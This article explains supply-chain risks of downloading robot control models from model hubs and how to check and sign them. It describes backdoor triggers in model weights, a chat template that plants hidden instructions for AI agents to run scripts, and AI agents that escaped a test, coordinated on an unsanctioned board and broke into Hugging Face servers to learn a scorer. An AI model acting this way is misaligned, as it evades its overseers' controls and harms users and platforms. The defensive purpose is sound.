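# Supply-chain risks of downloading pretrained vision-language-action robot models from open model repositories

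## What a downloaded robot model contains and how it reaches a robot

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that controls a robot. It turns camera images, a written instruction ("put the carrot in the bowl") and, in many designs, the robot's joint readings into movements. Roboticists call a model in this role a policy because it determines the robot's next actions from the current observation.

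Few robot builders can afford to train a vision-language-action model from scratch. In *OpenVLA*, Kim, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) trained an open model of the same name on 64 data-centre GPUs for 14 days, or 21,500 GPU-hours. They then adapted a version of it to a new task in 10 to 15 hours on a single GPU of the same type. Adapting the model took less than a thousandth of the GPU time, which is a strong reason to download a checkpoint (the saved weights of a trained model, with the settings needed to run it). Checkpoints are shared on model hubs, public sites where anyone can upload and download models, datasets and code. Builders then usually fine-tune the checkpoint by training it further on recordings from their own robot.

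The builder therefore runs strangers' files on a machine that can strike a person, and those strangers built on other people's files. Security engineers call the makers, files and tools involved a supply chain. An attacker who tampers with one part of it can reach everyone who depends on that part without breaking into their computers.

### From camera image to movement

OpenVLA is old by the standards of the field, but its makers documented it thoroughly, and *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes it as the backbone of numerous later systems. It has about seven billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Two vision encoders each divide a 224-by-224-pixel image into 256 patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers. SigLIP mostly captures what things are, and DINOv2 adds finer spatial detail. A small network, the projector, converts the lists into the form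 a language model uses for words. The language-model backbone, by far the largest part, is Meta's Llama 2, which processes the image patches and the instruction as one sequence.

A language model produces tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. To represent robot movements as tokens, Kim and colleagues divided the range of each movement into 256 bins and gave each bin its own token, overwriting the 256 least-used tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary. An action is a string of seven tokens: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper.

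Many newer models instead have a separate action head, a module that turns the backbone's internal signals directly into continuous numbers. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which introduced the successor recipe OpenVLA-OFT, replaces the language model's output layer with a four-layer network. Other heads use flow matching, which starts from random numbers and shifts them over several steps towards a plausible movement. Backbones have also shrunk. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) gives a range from 500 million to seven billion weights, with most between two and four billion.

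A policy can also output several actions at once, called an action chunk. Kim and colleagues compared their model with Diffusion Policy, a smaller non-VLA method that predicted 16 actions at a time on a robot running at 15 actions a second. The robot carried out the first eight before the policy made a new prediction, so the arm moved for about half a second without correction from the camera. Chunks make motion smoother and let a slow model control a fast robot, but they also delay the next chance to correct a bad prediction.

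Apart from those gaps, the control is closed-loop. The robot takes an observation, the policy computes an action, the robot moves, and the movement changes the next observation. This cycle takes three lines in the code that Hugging Face, which runs the best-known model hub, publishes for its robotics library LeRobot. OpenVLA runs about six cycles a second on a high-end consumer graphics card. Nobody checks an action before the motors carry it out, whereas a person using a chatbot might check its answer before acting on it.

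### The open models in use at the end of 2026

The models LeRobot supports are a fair guide to what people download. Version 0.7.0, from November 2026, supports 15 VLA models, including π0 and π0.5 from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, the Allen Institute for AI's MolmoAct2 and Hugging Face's own SmolVLA.

Physical Intelligence released the weights of π0 in February 2025 and those of π0.5 in September 2025, according to its code repository. Both models combine PaliGemma, a Google vision-language model of about three billion weights, with a flow-matching head. The company announced a newer model, π0.7, in April 2026, and in October it began offering its latest models through a cloud service, where customers upload data, fine-tune models and receive actions over the network. Customers of that service have no weight files to inspect and have to trust the company's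 servers instead.

GR00T N1.7 has a backbone of two billion weights and a flow-matching head, according to Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026). NVIDIA's *EARLY ACCESS* announcement of the model added a licence for production use, so it can be used in commercial humanoids as well as laboratory ones. SmolVLA is one of the smaller models, with a backbone of 500 million weights.

LeRobot's list does not include OpenVLA. That matters because much of the security evidence comes from attacks on OpenVLA and its direct descendants. There are exceptions, such as *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which also reports attacks on π0.5 and SpatialVLA.

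### The files in one repository

On the hub a model is a repository, a folder with a recorded history of changes. Each fixed version, or revision, has its own identifying code, the commit hash. A listing of openvla/openvla-7b from October 2025 shows 12 commits by two contributors and 15.1 GB of files. These are the ones that matter:

| Files | Size | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Three weight files ending in .safetensors | 15.1 GB | The model's weights |
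| model.safetensors.index.json | 94.8 kB | Maps each block of weights to its file |
| config.json | 60.7 kB | Architecture settings, action statistics, names of the Python classes to load |
| Three Python files | 44.7 kB | Code that builds the model and prepares its inputs |
| Processor and tokenizer files | about 2.3 MB | Image settings and the vocabulary |
| README.md | 5.05 kB | The model card |

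The weights take up nearly all the space, and nobody can tell what they do by reading them. Kim and colleagues built OpenVLA from Prismatic, a vision-language model that combines SigLIP, DINOv2 and Llama 2. The developers of those three published the weights but not the training data. A builder who uses OpenVLA therefore relies on at least four earlier models, even if they trust the OpenVLA team completely.

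In an OpenVLA-type configuration file on Hugging Face, the auto_map entry specifies which Python classes the loading library should take from the repository, and the norm_stats entry holds the action-normalisation statistics. Software needs these statistics, which are specific to each robot and dataset, to convert the model's raw outputs from a standard scale into real distances and angles. Kim and colleagues set the range of OpenVLA's 256 action bins from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the movements in the training data, so that outliers would not stretch the scale.

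Suppose, with invented numbers, that those percentiles for sideways motion are −2 cm and +2 cm per step. Each bin then covers about 0.16 mm. If someone changes the two figures in the file to −4 and +4, the same weights will move the arm twice as far sideways at every step. Checking only the weight files would not reveal the change. The same error can happen by accident, because the user chooses which robot's statistics to apply when requesting an action and can choose the wrong ones. Where the statistics are stored depends on the model's format. OpenVLA's repository for the same model in its original training format keeps them in a separate file.

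The processor files determine how software resizes an image and splits an instruction into tokens. The Python files define the network itself, and the library runs them on the user's machine if the user permits it. The latest commit in OpenVLA's listing updated one of these Python files to match the team's public code, well after the weights were uploaded. The update was routine maintenance, but two people who downloaded "openvla-7b" at different times may have run different code.

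The model card is the repository's front page. OpenVLA's card describes the training data, the expected inputs, the seven output numbers and the MIT licence, and it warns that the model will not work on robots outside its training mix without further training. It also includes a short loading script for readers to copy, which already enables permission to run the repository's Python files. In November 2025, the card's counter showed 762,383 downloads in a month, but it is not known how many of those ended up on a robot.

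### From the hub to the robot

Hugging Face had more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). The post announced that NVIDIA had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion and would keep the platform open to every model builder. In October, the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would give NVIDIA control of a key distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report summarised in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The purchase had not closed by December 4, 2026. *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the target, subject to regulatory approval. If the purchase goes through, NVIDIA, which publishes GR00T, will also own the site where people download GR00T and its rivals.

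A builder usually starts by typing a repository name into a command. LeRobot's training command takes the names of a hub checkpoint and a dataset, downloads both and starts fine-tuning. The dataset holds demonstrations, typically recordings of a person steering the robot through the task. It can be small; Kim and colleagues used between 10 and 150 demonstrations per task.

In a comparison of fine-tuning methods, updating all 7.2 billion weights gave a success rate of 69.7% on a set of tabletop tasks. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights, gave 68.2% while training 1.4% as many parameters. With 33 attempts per method, the two results are indistinguishable. LoRA needs about a third of the memory of full fine-tuning, which makes it the natural choice for a small team, and it leaves every downloaded weight unchanged.

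Training produces a new checkpoint, which many builders upload to the hub. LeRobot's cloud training service does this automatically at the end of a run. Other people can then start from that checkpoint, so a flaw in a popular base model can spread to repositories whose owners never downloaded the original.

OpenVLA needs about 15 GB of graphics memory, more than many robots carry, so its developers provide a policy server, a program on a separate computer that receives camera images and streams actions back to the robot. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026) describes an asynchronous version, in which the server can compute the next actions while the robot is still carrying out the previous ones. The network link between the server and the robot must then be protected too.

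How a model is run can by itself change how well a robot performs. When Kim and colleagues compressed OpenVLA's weights to 8 bits each, success on one set of tasks fell from 71.3% to 58.1%, but at 4 bits it was 71.9%. The 8-bit version ran too slowly on their hardware, at 1.2 actions a second compared with five in the robot's training data. A builder whose downloaded policy performs poorly should rule out such causes before suspecting sabotage.

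Some builders skip fine-tuning. Hugging Face publishes a MolmoAct2 checkpoint for a popular low-cost arm, and a builder can set the arm moving with a single command that contains the repository's name, the robot's port and an instruction. The builder then has no natural point at which to inspect the downloaded model before the arm moves.

### Backdoors and how researchers score them

Researchers are most concerned about an alteration called a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone trains or edits into a model. It stays dormant until a trigger appears, which can be an object on the table, a pattern in the image, a word in the instruction or a particular robot pose. Zhou and colleagues used everyday objects, such as a blue mug, as triggers.

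The attacker wants a tampered model *g* that behaves almost the same as the clean model *f* on every ordinary input *x*, so *g*(*x*) ≈ *f*(*x*). On every input *x′* that contains the trigger, *g* should output the attacker's chosen action *y\**, so *g*(*x′*) = *y\**. The second equation should still hold after the user fine-tunes *g* on clean data.

The first condition makes a backdoor hard to notice. Robot builders judge a policy by its rollouts, which are complete attempts at a task. A well-made backdoor barely changes the clean success rate, which is the share of rollouts without a trigger in which the policy completes its task.

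Most of the published figures come from LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks in which an arm picks up, places and otherwise handles household objects. Four groups of these tasks appear repeatedly: Spatial varies the layout, Object varies the things to be handled, Goal varies the task, and LIBERO-10 has ten longer tasks. Zhou and colleagues' untampered OpenVLA model completed between 95.1% and 98.1% of its rollouts on the four groups, so a drop in performance would be easy to see.

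To express that drop as one number they use a formula for attack success rate (ASR) from an earlier attack, BadVLA:

ASR = min(1, (1 − T₁/C₁) × (T₀/C₀))

*T* is the tampered model's success rate and *C* is the clean model's. The subscript 1 means the trigger is present, and 0 means it is absent. The first bracket measures how much the trigger reduces success. The second lowers the attack's score if the tampered model performs worse than the clean one without the trigger, and it is capped at 1 in case the tampered model performs slightly better. The clean model's success rate is also measured with and without the trigger, because an extra object on the table can interfere with an untampered model too. On LIBERO-10, adding the trigger object lowered the clean model's success rate from 95.1% to 93.2%.

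In an invented example, a clean model succeeds 96% of the time with or without the trigger, while a tampered one succeeds 95% of the time without it and 5% with it. The first bracket is 1 − 5/96, or 0.948, and the second is 95/96, or 0.990. Their product is an ASR of 93.8%. A builder who tested both models only without the trigger would find a difference of one percentage point.

Because the formula multiplies two quantities, very different attacks can get the same ASR, which makes the score hard to interpret without the success rates behind it. Measured against the same clean model, a tampered policy that succeeds 96% of the time without the trigger and 48% with it has an ASR of 50%. So does one that succeeds 48% of the time without the trigger and never with it. The first would pass an ordinary test and then fail about half the time when the trigger appears, while almost any builder would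 reject the second in early testing.

The formula also measures the drop in task success, not whether the robot obeys the attacker. An arm that freezes, one that drops the cup and one that swings at a bystander on command all count equally as failed rollouts. A robot that finishes its task but takes a dangerous route counts as a successful rollout, and the attack scores close to zero. Zhou and colleagues train their backdoor towards a chosen action *y\**, but this score does not measure whether the robot performed it. Other researchers define ASR by the attacker's intended movement, so percentages from different papers may not be comparable.

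## Where tampering can enter, and what has happened so far

Many parties handle a checkpoint before it reaches a robot, and someone could alter it at any stage. The table lists the stages in order, from the backbone to the hub's own servers. The middle stages are the easiest to attack. Persuading a laboratory to build on an altered backbone is hard, and so is breaking into a hub, but anyone can open a free account and upload an altered copy of a well-known model.

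| Entry point | What the attacker needs | What they can change | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained backbone | A backbone that VLA developers choose to build on | How the model processes images or words, in every VLA model built on it | The VLA developers, before they train it further |
| Shared robot dataset | An upload that other people add to their training data | The movements a policy learns; sometimes code that runs when software opens the data | Anyone who reviews the recordings and the loading code |
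| Publisher's account | A password, or an access token that allows uploads | Any file in the publisher's repositories | The publisher, from an unexpected commit |
| Lookalike or re-registered name | A free account | Everything in the repository | The real publisher; users who check the account name |
| Unofficial copy or conversion | A free account and a reason for people to prefer the copy | Everything in the repository | Users who compare it with the original |
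| Later update | Control of a repository that people already use | Any file, after early users have checked it | Users who compare revisions |
| The hub | A way into its servers | Potentially any repository | The hub's security staff; users who kept earlier copies |

### The backbone and the robot data

OpenVLA's makers built on other people's models, and the closest experimental evidence on the risk of doing so concerns image classifiers. In *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) altered four pretrained models of the kind that people download and adapt to their own tasks. Such a model turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image's content, and the user trains a small classifier to turn embeddings into labels.

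For their attack, Wang and colleagues picked a target such as "dog" and altered the model so that any picture containing their trigger received almost the same embedding as a picture of a dog. They also designed the trigger so that even the unaltered model gave it a somewhat dog-like embedding. If the user's own data included dogs, fine-tuning would then tend to preserve the link between the trigger and the target. On most of the six classification tasks tested, the trigger produced the chosen label nearly 100% of the time. The attackers didn't need to know anything about the user's data, and they needed at most ten reference pictures of each target.

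These experiments did not test robot policies, and the result may not carry over. OpenVLA's developers trained their backbone further on 970,000 robot recordings, which probably gives an inherited backdoor more chance to fade than a small set of labelled pictures would. A policy also has no class label for an attacker to target. But it relies on embeddings to tell a bowl from a plate, so a trigger that made it confuse the two could send the arm to the wrong one.

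VLA developers are best placed to catch an altered backbone because they can compare their download with the publisher's original. Training on robot data usually changes the backbone's weights, so a builder who downloads the finished checkpoint can't use the same comparison to detect tampering.

OpenVLA's 970,000 training recordings came from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of many separate datasets. A contributor to such a pool could tamper with a model without access to its weights, because the policy learns to reproduce the movements in the recordings, including any the contributor staged. Reviewers could spot staged movements in principle, but watching every recording once would take about 2,700 hours, assuming ten seconds each. A small builder who adds strangers' recordings to a few dozen of their own has far fewer to review and could reasonably watch them all.

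A dataset can also harm the computer that opens it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began when a malicious dataset made one of the hub's processing machines run the attacker's code, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

### Accounts and names

An attacker who obtains a publisher's password, or an access token that allows uploads, can replace the official checkpoint under its official name. Access tokens are strings of characters that let programs act for an account, and developers routinely give them to training scripts and servers. One of the commands that Hugging Face displays for a personal copy of OpenVLA passes a token into the container that runs the model, where malicious code could read it. Trying out a malicious repository could therefore let an attacker take over the developer's own repository.

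Tokens can also leak from the hub. *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* (Gülen, 2024) reported unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored in Spaces, Hugging Face's service for demonstration apps. After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. The publisher is most likely to notice a hijacked account, because the repository's history shows a commit they did not make. Other users see an update from the usual account and have little reason to doubt it.

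An attacker can impersonate a publisher without stealing anything. On May 7, 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in Open-OSS/privacy-filter, a repository made to look like OpenAI's Privacy Filter. According to its report, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the uploader had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and added a script that fetched password-stealing software for Windows. The repository was near the top of Hugging Face's trending list and had more than 200,000 downloads before the site removed it.

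A campaign that began in September 2026 targeted people who run AI models on servers with graphics cards, which robot teams also use for fine-tuning. The security company Pluto Security traced 31 malicious repositories to seven Hugging Face accounts, as reported in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026). The repositories posed as small test versions of Qwen2, a language model from Alibaba.

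The most popular of them, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no neural network. If the user allowed the repository's Python files to run, a script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. Some versions also gave the attacker a remote command line. OpenVLA's standard loading script requests the same permission, so its users are accustomed to granting it.

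By October 28 the fake had 28,412 downloads. Hugging Face's automatic scanners, from Protect AI and JFrog, had not caught it because they searched for known malware and dangerous file formats and missed what the Python code did. Pluto discovered the first wave only because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope then removed the linked accounts. Another 19 repositories appeared a few days later, and one copy of the most popular fake was still online when Antipov's article came out on October 31.

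Pluto's researchers warned that downloads should not be counted as infections. The proceeds were modest, with about $5,000 in the attacker's main wallet. Nine machines that seemed to belong to one cluster began mining at the same moment and stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator stepped in. Still, the repository reached 28,412 downloads with no model in it, so a high count is poor evidence that anyone has used a model successfully, let alone inspected it.

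Smaller cases follow the same pattern. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes an unrelated fake from March 2026 that was downloaded 108 times in three days and that none of the site's scanners had flagged. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an AI agent published credential-stealing fakes in November, and Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day.

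Re-registration of a deleted account's name is harder to catch than a lookalike, which a careful user can spot by reading the account name. A loading command identifies a model only by account and repository, as in openvla/openvla-7b. If an owner deletes their account and the hub later lets someone else take the name, commands in old scripts and tutorials that use it would fetch the new owner's files. The previous owner may no longer be checking for misuse of the name, and the people most at risk are those whose scripts have worked for years. A script that also requests a particular commit hash should fail, because the new repository would not contain that revision.

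### Unofficial copies and conversions

Hugging Face hosts many personal copies of openvla-7b, which people make for ordinary reasons such as testing code changes or keeping a fixed version. Nothing suggests that the two copies described here are malicious. They show how much a visitor can learn from a repository's page.

The copy at ciccio42/openvla-7b reproduces the original model card, including the statement that the OpenVLA team developed the model. It had 21 downloads in a month. The page has two sets of loading instructions. The set at the top, which Hugging Face generates automatically, fetches the files in ciccio42's account. The set in the copied card still fetches the official openvla/openvla-7b, so a user who runs it could test the official model while believing they had tested the copy. Both sets allow Python files in the repository they fetch to run.

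The second copy, *openvla-7b-devel*, has modified code. The user tt1225 had made 33 commits to it by the time of a September 2025 listing. After uploading the files, they updated modeling_prismatic.py, which defines the network. The three Python files total 45.4 kB, against 44.7 kB in an October 2025 listing of the official repository, so the code differs from the official version. Changes are to be expected in a repository whose name ends in "devel", but anyone else who loads the model and allows its code to run is running tt1225's edits, and would have to read them to know what they do.

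The weight files total 15.1 GB in both repositories, but matching sizes are weak evidence that the weights are the same. Changing a weight's value doesn't change the file's size, so an altered copy could match the original in everything the page displays.

An attacker who uploaded a tampered copy of a model would need to give people a reason to choose it over the official one, such as a smaller file, a format the official publisher does not offer, or fine-tuning for a popular robot arm. Conversions are especially hard to check. Even an honest conversion to another format or a lower precision changes the weight files, so a user cannot verify it by checking that they match the official ones. The user has to repeat the conversion from the official files or trust the person who did it.

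### What the Malspark scan found and could not see

On November 26, 2026, the Malspark project scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for two kinds of tampering, according to *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026). It found five malicious models, which had been downloaded a total of 2,428 times by the following day. All five were in GGUF, a file format for running language models on personal computers. GGUF files often come from someone other than the model's developer.

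The attackers used the chat template, a small program stored with a language model that assembles the text the model reads before each reply. The account timdedid published three of the models. When the user's message contained a certain phrase, their template added a hidden instruction to download and run a script, aimed at any AI agent with access to the computer's command line. The account Mir2k published the other two and hid a remote-control program for Windows at the end of each file, after the weights, where loading software never reads. Their template included an instruction for the model to begin each answer with a command that, if the user ran it, would unpack and start the program.

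According to Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026), the Mir2k account uploaded its models on November 22 and 24 with templates that did nothing unusual. On November 26 it replaced both templates with malicious ones. Anyone who downloaded a model again after that received the malicious version, even if they had checked the original template. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the account had also created 12 empty repositories named after expected but unreleased models. Antivirus programs and scanners for malicious pickle files, a format that can run code when opened, raised no alert on the live files. Hugging Face has since disabled the five models.

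Model repositories often change after release, as when the OpenVLA team updated its Python code, so a malicious change can pass as routine. A builder whose script always fetches the latest revision accepts every change without reviewing it.

Only part of this would transfer to a robot model. OpenVLA's weights are in the safetensors format, and Düzgün notes that the loading software for safetensors rejects a file with unexplained bytes at the end. Repositories that use safetensors can contain chat templates in separate files, but a policy that outputs movements has no chat window in which to show anyone a command. If a VLA model's software uses a template to prepare the instruction, a poisoned template could still change what the policy reads.

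Five repositories in 3,273,389 is about one in 655,000. Among the 226,310 repositories that held GGUF files, by Faisal's figures, it is about one in 45,000. Neither number is the rate of malicious models on the hub, because the scan looked for poisoned templates and hidden bytes, while the fake Qwen2 repositories did their damage through Python code.

The scan also could not detect a backdoor in the weights, because it examined files without running the models, and altered weights are ordinary numbers stored where a file normally holds its weights. Malspark's cleaning tool rebuilds a suspicious file without the hidden program but leaves the weights unchanged, so a backdoor in them would survive.

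### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

An intruder inside the hub could reach many publishers' repositories without deceiving any publisher. In July 2026, AI agents got into Hugging Face's production systems after escaping from a test environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a commentator's reconstruction, dates their entry into those systems to July 11 and the end of their access to July 13. The agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

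In its first disclosure of the attack, on July 16, Hugging Face wrote that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and that it had verified its published software packages as clean. It was still assessing whether the agents had reached customer data. According to the company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the benchmark, and affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages. Hugging Face based these findings on about 17,600 recovered actions, which it matched against its own platform logs.

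The agents had, however, obtained write permissions. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face found no unauthorised commit and no altered package that had shipped, but notes that this doesn't mean the agents were unable to make changes. The finding relies on the records the company recovered, so it could miss changes that those records don't show.

The evaluation organisation METR sent investigators to OpenAI to study the agents' side of the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, whereas Hugging Face had inferred that they wanted to steal the solutions. Neither aim required changing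 anyone's model, which is some reassurance that does not depend on Hugging Face's logs. But METR's main findings concern what the agents did and why, and do not independently confirm that the hosted models were unaltered. For that, the public has to rely on Hugging Face and the outside forensic specialists it hired.

The same access would have been more dangerous if someone had wanted to use it to alter a popular checkpoint. A builder who saved a copy of a model before July could compare it with the current version on the hub instead of relying on the company's assurances.

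### How likely is a poisoned robot model?

None of the hub incidents described above involved a VLA model, and investigators did not report a backdoor in the weights in any of them. Most of the attackers wanted passwords, computing power or control of someone's PC, and ordinary malware was enough. This record supports the sceptical view that default passwords and exposed network services endanger robots more than poisoned weights do.

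Sceptics argue mainly that a backdoor takes more effort than other ways of attacking a robot. The attacker has to build one that leaves the policy working well, persuade people to adopt the model, and hope that the alteration survives fine-tuning. The trigger then has to appear in front of the right robot. Someone who finds a robot's computer with its factory password still set, or a policy server that accepts connections from anyone on the network, can often move the arm the same day. They can also choose when to act and try again if the attack fails, and they don't need to know anything about neural networks.

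The absence of poisoned robot models from these reports is much weaker evidence of safety than the absence of a known virus would be. Investigators find malicious code because it leaves traces, such as a network connection or a cryptocurrency miner using up the processor. A backdoor in a policy leaves no such trace while it is dormant, and when it acts, the robot may just seem to have made a mistake. The Malspark scan covered every public model on the largest hub but would have missed any such backdoor.

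Network defences also don't remove a backdoor from a model's weights. A robot with strong passwords and no internet connection would still do whatever its policy had learned to do when it saw the trigger. One altered checkpoint can spread to every model fine-tuned from it, whereas an intruder has to find exposed robots one at a time. *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) showed that commercial AI agents can now edit a backdoor into a vision-language model's weights without training the model, which reduces the effort and skill an attacker needs.

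If the trigger is an everyday object, like the blue mug that Zhou and colleagues used, nobody has to be present to set off the backdoor. But a common object is also more likely to turn up during the builder's own tests and expose the backdoor early. A rare trigger avoids that, but someone has to put it in front of the camera, and a person who can get that close to a robot may have simpler ways to interfere with it. A backdoor therefore seems best suited to an attacker who wants to sabotage many robots and doesn't much care which ones, or to one who wants the damage to look like an accident. Neither description fits the people behind the fake Qwen2 models, who wanted quick money.

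The sceptics have the stronger argument about what a builder should do first, which is to change the passwords and close the policy server to outsiders before searching for backdoors. Builders should also check where a model came from at this stage, because the check takes little time and guards against both backdoors and intruders. Malicious Python code in a model repository can give a stranger the same control over the robot's computer as a factory password.

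## Checking who published a model and fixing the version

Before opening any files, a builder can check which account published a model and make sure every later download contains the same bytes. Both steps take free tools and some record-keeping. They guard against fakes, altered copies and malicious updates, but they don't show whether the original publisher's model is safe.

### From the paper to a stored copy

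Builders can best start from the authors' paper, project page or code repository, rather than the hub's search box. OpenVLA's model card links to all three, but a copied card would include the same links. A link from the project page to the hub is harder to fake, because an attacker would have to alter a page that the authors control. One personal account hosts NVIDIA's *Model Overview* card, which lists NVIDIA as the developer of GR00T N1.7. A builder who wants the official files can instead start from the announcement NVIDIA (2026) published in April.

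The builder should then compare the account name, letter by letter, with the one in the authors' link. Some organisations also have a verified badge on their hub page, which according to Hugging Face's *Advanced Security* requires a verified web domain and a Team or Enterprise plan. The badge helps if the builder recognises the domain. Its absence means little, since a university laboratory may have no reason to buy the plan.

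The next step is to fix the version. Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* explains that the download command fetches the latest commit on the main branch unless the user adds the `--revision` option. This option accepts a branch name, a tag or a commit hash. Publishers can move branches and tags to different files, so only the hash is reliable. The site's pages show a seven-character abbreviation, such as 31f090d, but Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* specifies that the download function needs the full hash.

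A builder who had fixed OpenVLA at revision f7ad868, for example, would not have received the later update to its Python code. The loading script on OpenVLA's model card doesn't specify a revision, and it fetches the processor and the model from the hub in separate calls. Both calls need the revision hash, or an old model could run with a new processor.

Builders who fix the version also stop receiving repairs automatically. To update, they should read what changed, test the new revision and then replace the old hash with the new one.

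A commit hash can't retrieve a revision that has disappeared from the repository, so the builder should keep a copy of everything they downloaded and have the robot's scripts load from that copy. In April 2026, the history of NVIDIA's *GR00T-N1.6-3B* had a single commit, labelled a "super-squash" of the main branch. Squashing merges all earlier commits into one, so visitors can no longer see what changed between versions, and anyone who recorded an earlier hash may be unable to download that revision again.

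Users also need to check the publisher and fix the version of anything else the model loads. deformable-bench's *GR00T N1.7*, a policy for flattening T-shirts, contains only the fine-tuned GR00T weights. Its configuration file points to a separate NVIDIA repository, Cosmos-Reason2-2B, for the vision-language backbone. Even if a user fixes the policy's revision, the backbone could still change unless the loading code fixes its revision too. The same precautions apply to datasets, which also support the `--revision` option.

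### What a digest can show

A digest is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's bytes. The usual algorithm, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, written as 64 characters. Changing even one letter changes the digest, so the digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. No one knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 digest, so files with matching digests are, in practice, identical.

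Comparing digests catches changes that a file listing cannot show. For example, doubling the action limits in a configuration file can leave its size the same but produces a different digest. The builder should therefore compute digests for every file, including small ones such as statistics.json, which sits beside the weights in the GR00T N1.6 repository. At an assumed 500 megabytes a second, computing digests for OpenVLA's 15.1 GB would take only about half a minute.

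A digest check is only as reliable as the value the builder compares the digest with. hanouticelina (2025) wrote a command for Hugging Face's download tool that computes the checksums of downloaded files and compares them with those on the hub. It also lists files missing from either the builder's computer or the hub. This is a good way to find damaged downloads and files altered on the builder's computer. However, an intruder with full control of the hub could change both a file and its listed checksum. The builder could detect this by comparing the file's digest with one recorded earlier and stored elsewhere.

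On a first download, the builder has no earlier digests to compare against. If the model's paper or project page lists digests, the builder could use those. Otherwise, the builder has to trust the account and the hub for the first download, and the digests can only show whether later downloads differ from it.

### How a publisher signs a model

A signature connects a digest to a person or organisation. The publisher has a pair of keys: a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. For a file *x* with digest *H*(*x*), the publisher computes

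*s* = Sign(private key, *H*(*x*)).

A user who receives a file *x′* computes its digest and runs

Verify(public key, *H*(*x′*), *s*).

The check succeeds if *x′* is identical to *x* and *s* came from the matching private key. An attacker who alters the file can compute its new digest, but can't produce a valid signature without the private key.

A model consists of many files, and signing each one separately would let an attacker mix files from different versions. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, therefore supports a common format called OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a single signature that covers weights, configuration files, tokenizers and any other files in the release. The free tool behind it, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025),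 works as follows:

1. The publisher's computer calculates a digest for every file and writes a manifest, a list of file paths with their digests.
2. The publisher signs the manifest and releases the signature as a separate file, so the model itself stays unchanged.
3. The user's computer checks that the signature on the manifest is valid and comes from the identity the user expects.
4. It then calculates the digests of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. Any mismatch makes verification fail.

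Publishers can use an ordinary key or certificate for the second step, but keeping a private key safe for years is tedious, and anyone who steals it can sign anything. Google (2025) recommends Sigstore, a set of free signing services that removes the need for a long-lived key. The publisher logs in through an account with a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate that ties the signature to that account (Sigstore, *Taming the Wild West of ML*).

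Sigstore also records each signing in a transparency log, a public list that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. The user's software checks that the signature appears there. If a dishonest employee signed a malicious model with the laboratory's account, verification would succeed, but the log would contain an entry that the laboratory didn't expect. Someone has to check the log to notice that entry, and Sigstore advises publishers to monitor it for uses of their identity.

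To verify a signature, the user must also supply the name of the expected signer. The instructions in IBM's *Signature verification*, for the company's Granite models, specify both an IBM email address and IBM's own login service. The user should get the expected identity from the publisher's own site, like the link to the repository, because an attacker's signature would pass if the user copied the signer's name from a fake repository. Users should also treat a missing signature as a failure if the publisher normally signs, because an attacker who can't forge a signature can still delete it.

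A signature protects only the files in its manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that worked through templates and other supporting files, which publishers commonly leave unsigned when they sign the weights. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would have stopped the attack. For a robot model, the manifest should include the Python files and the action statistics as well as the weights.

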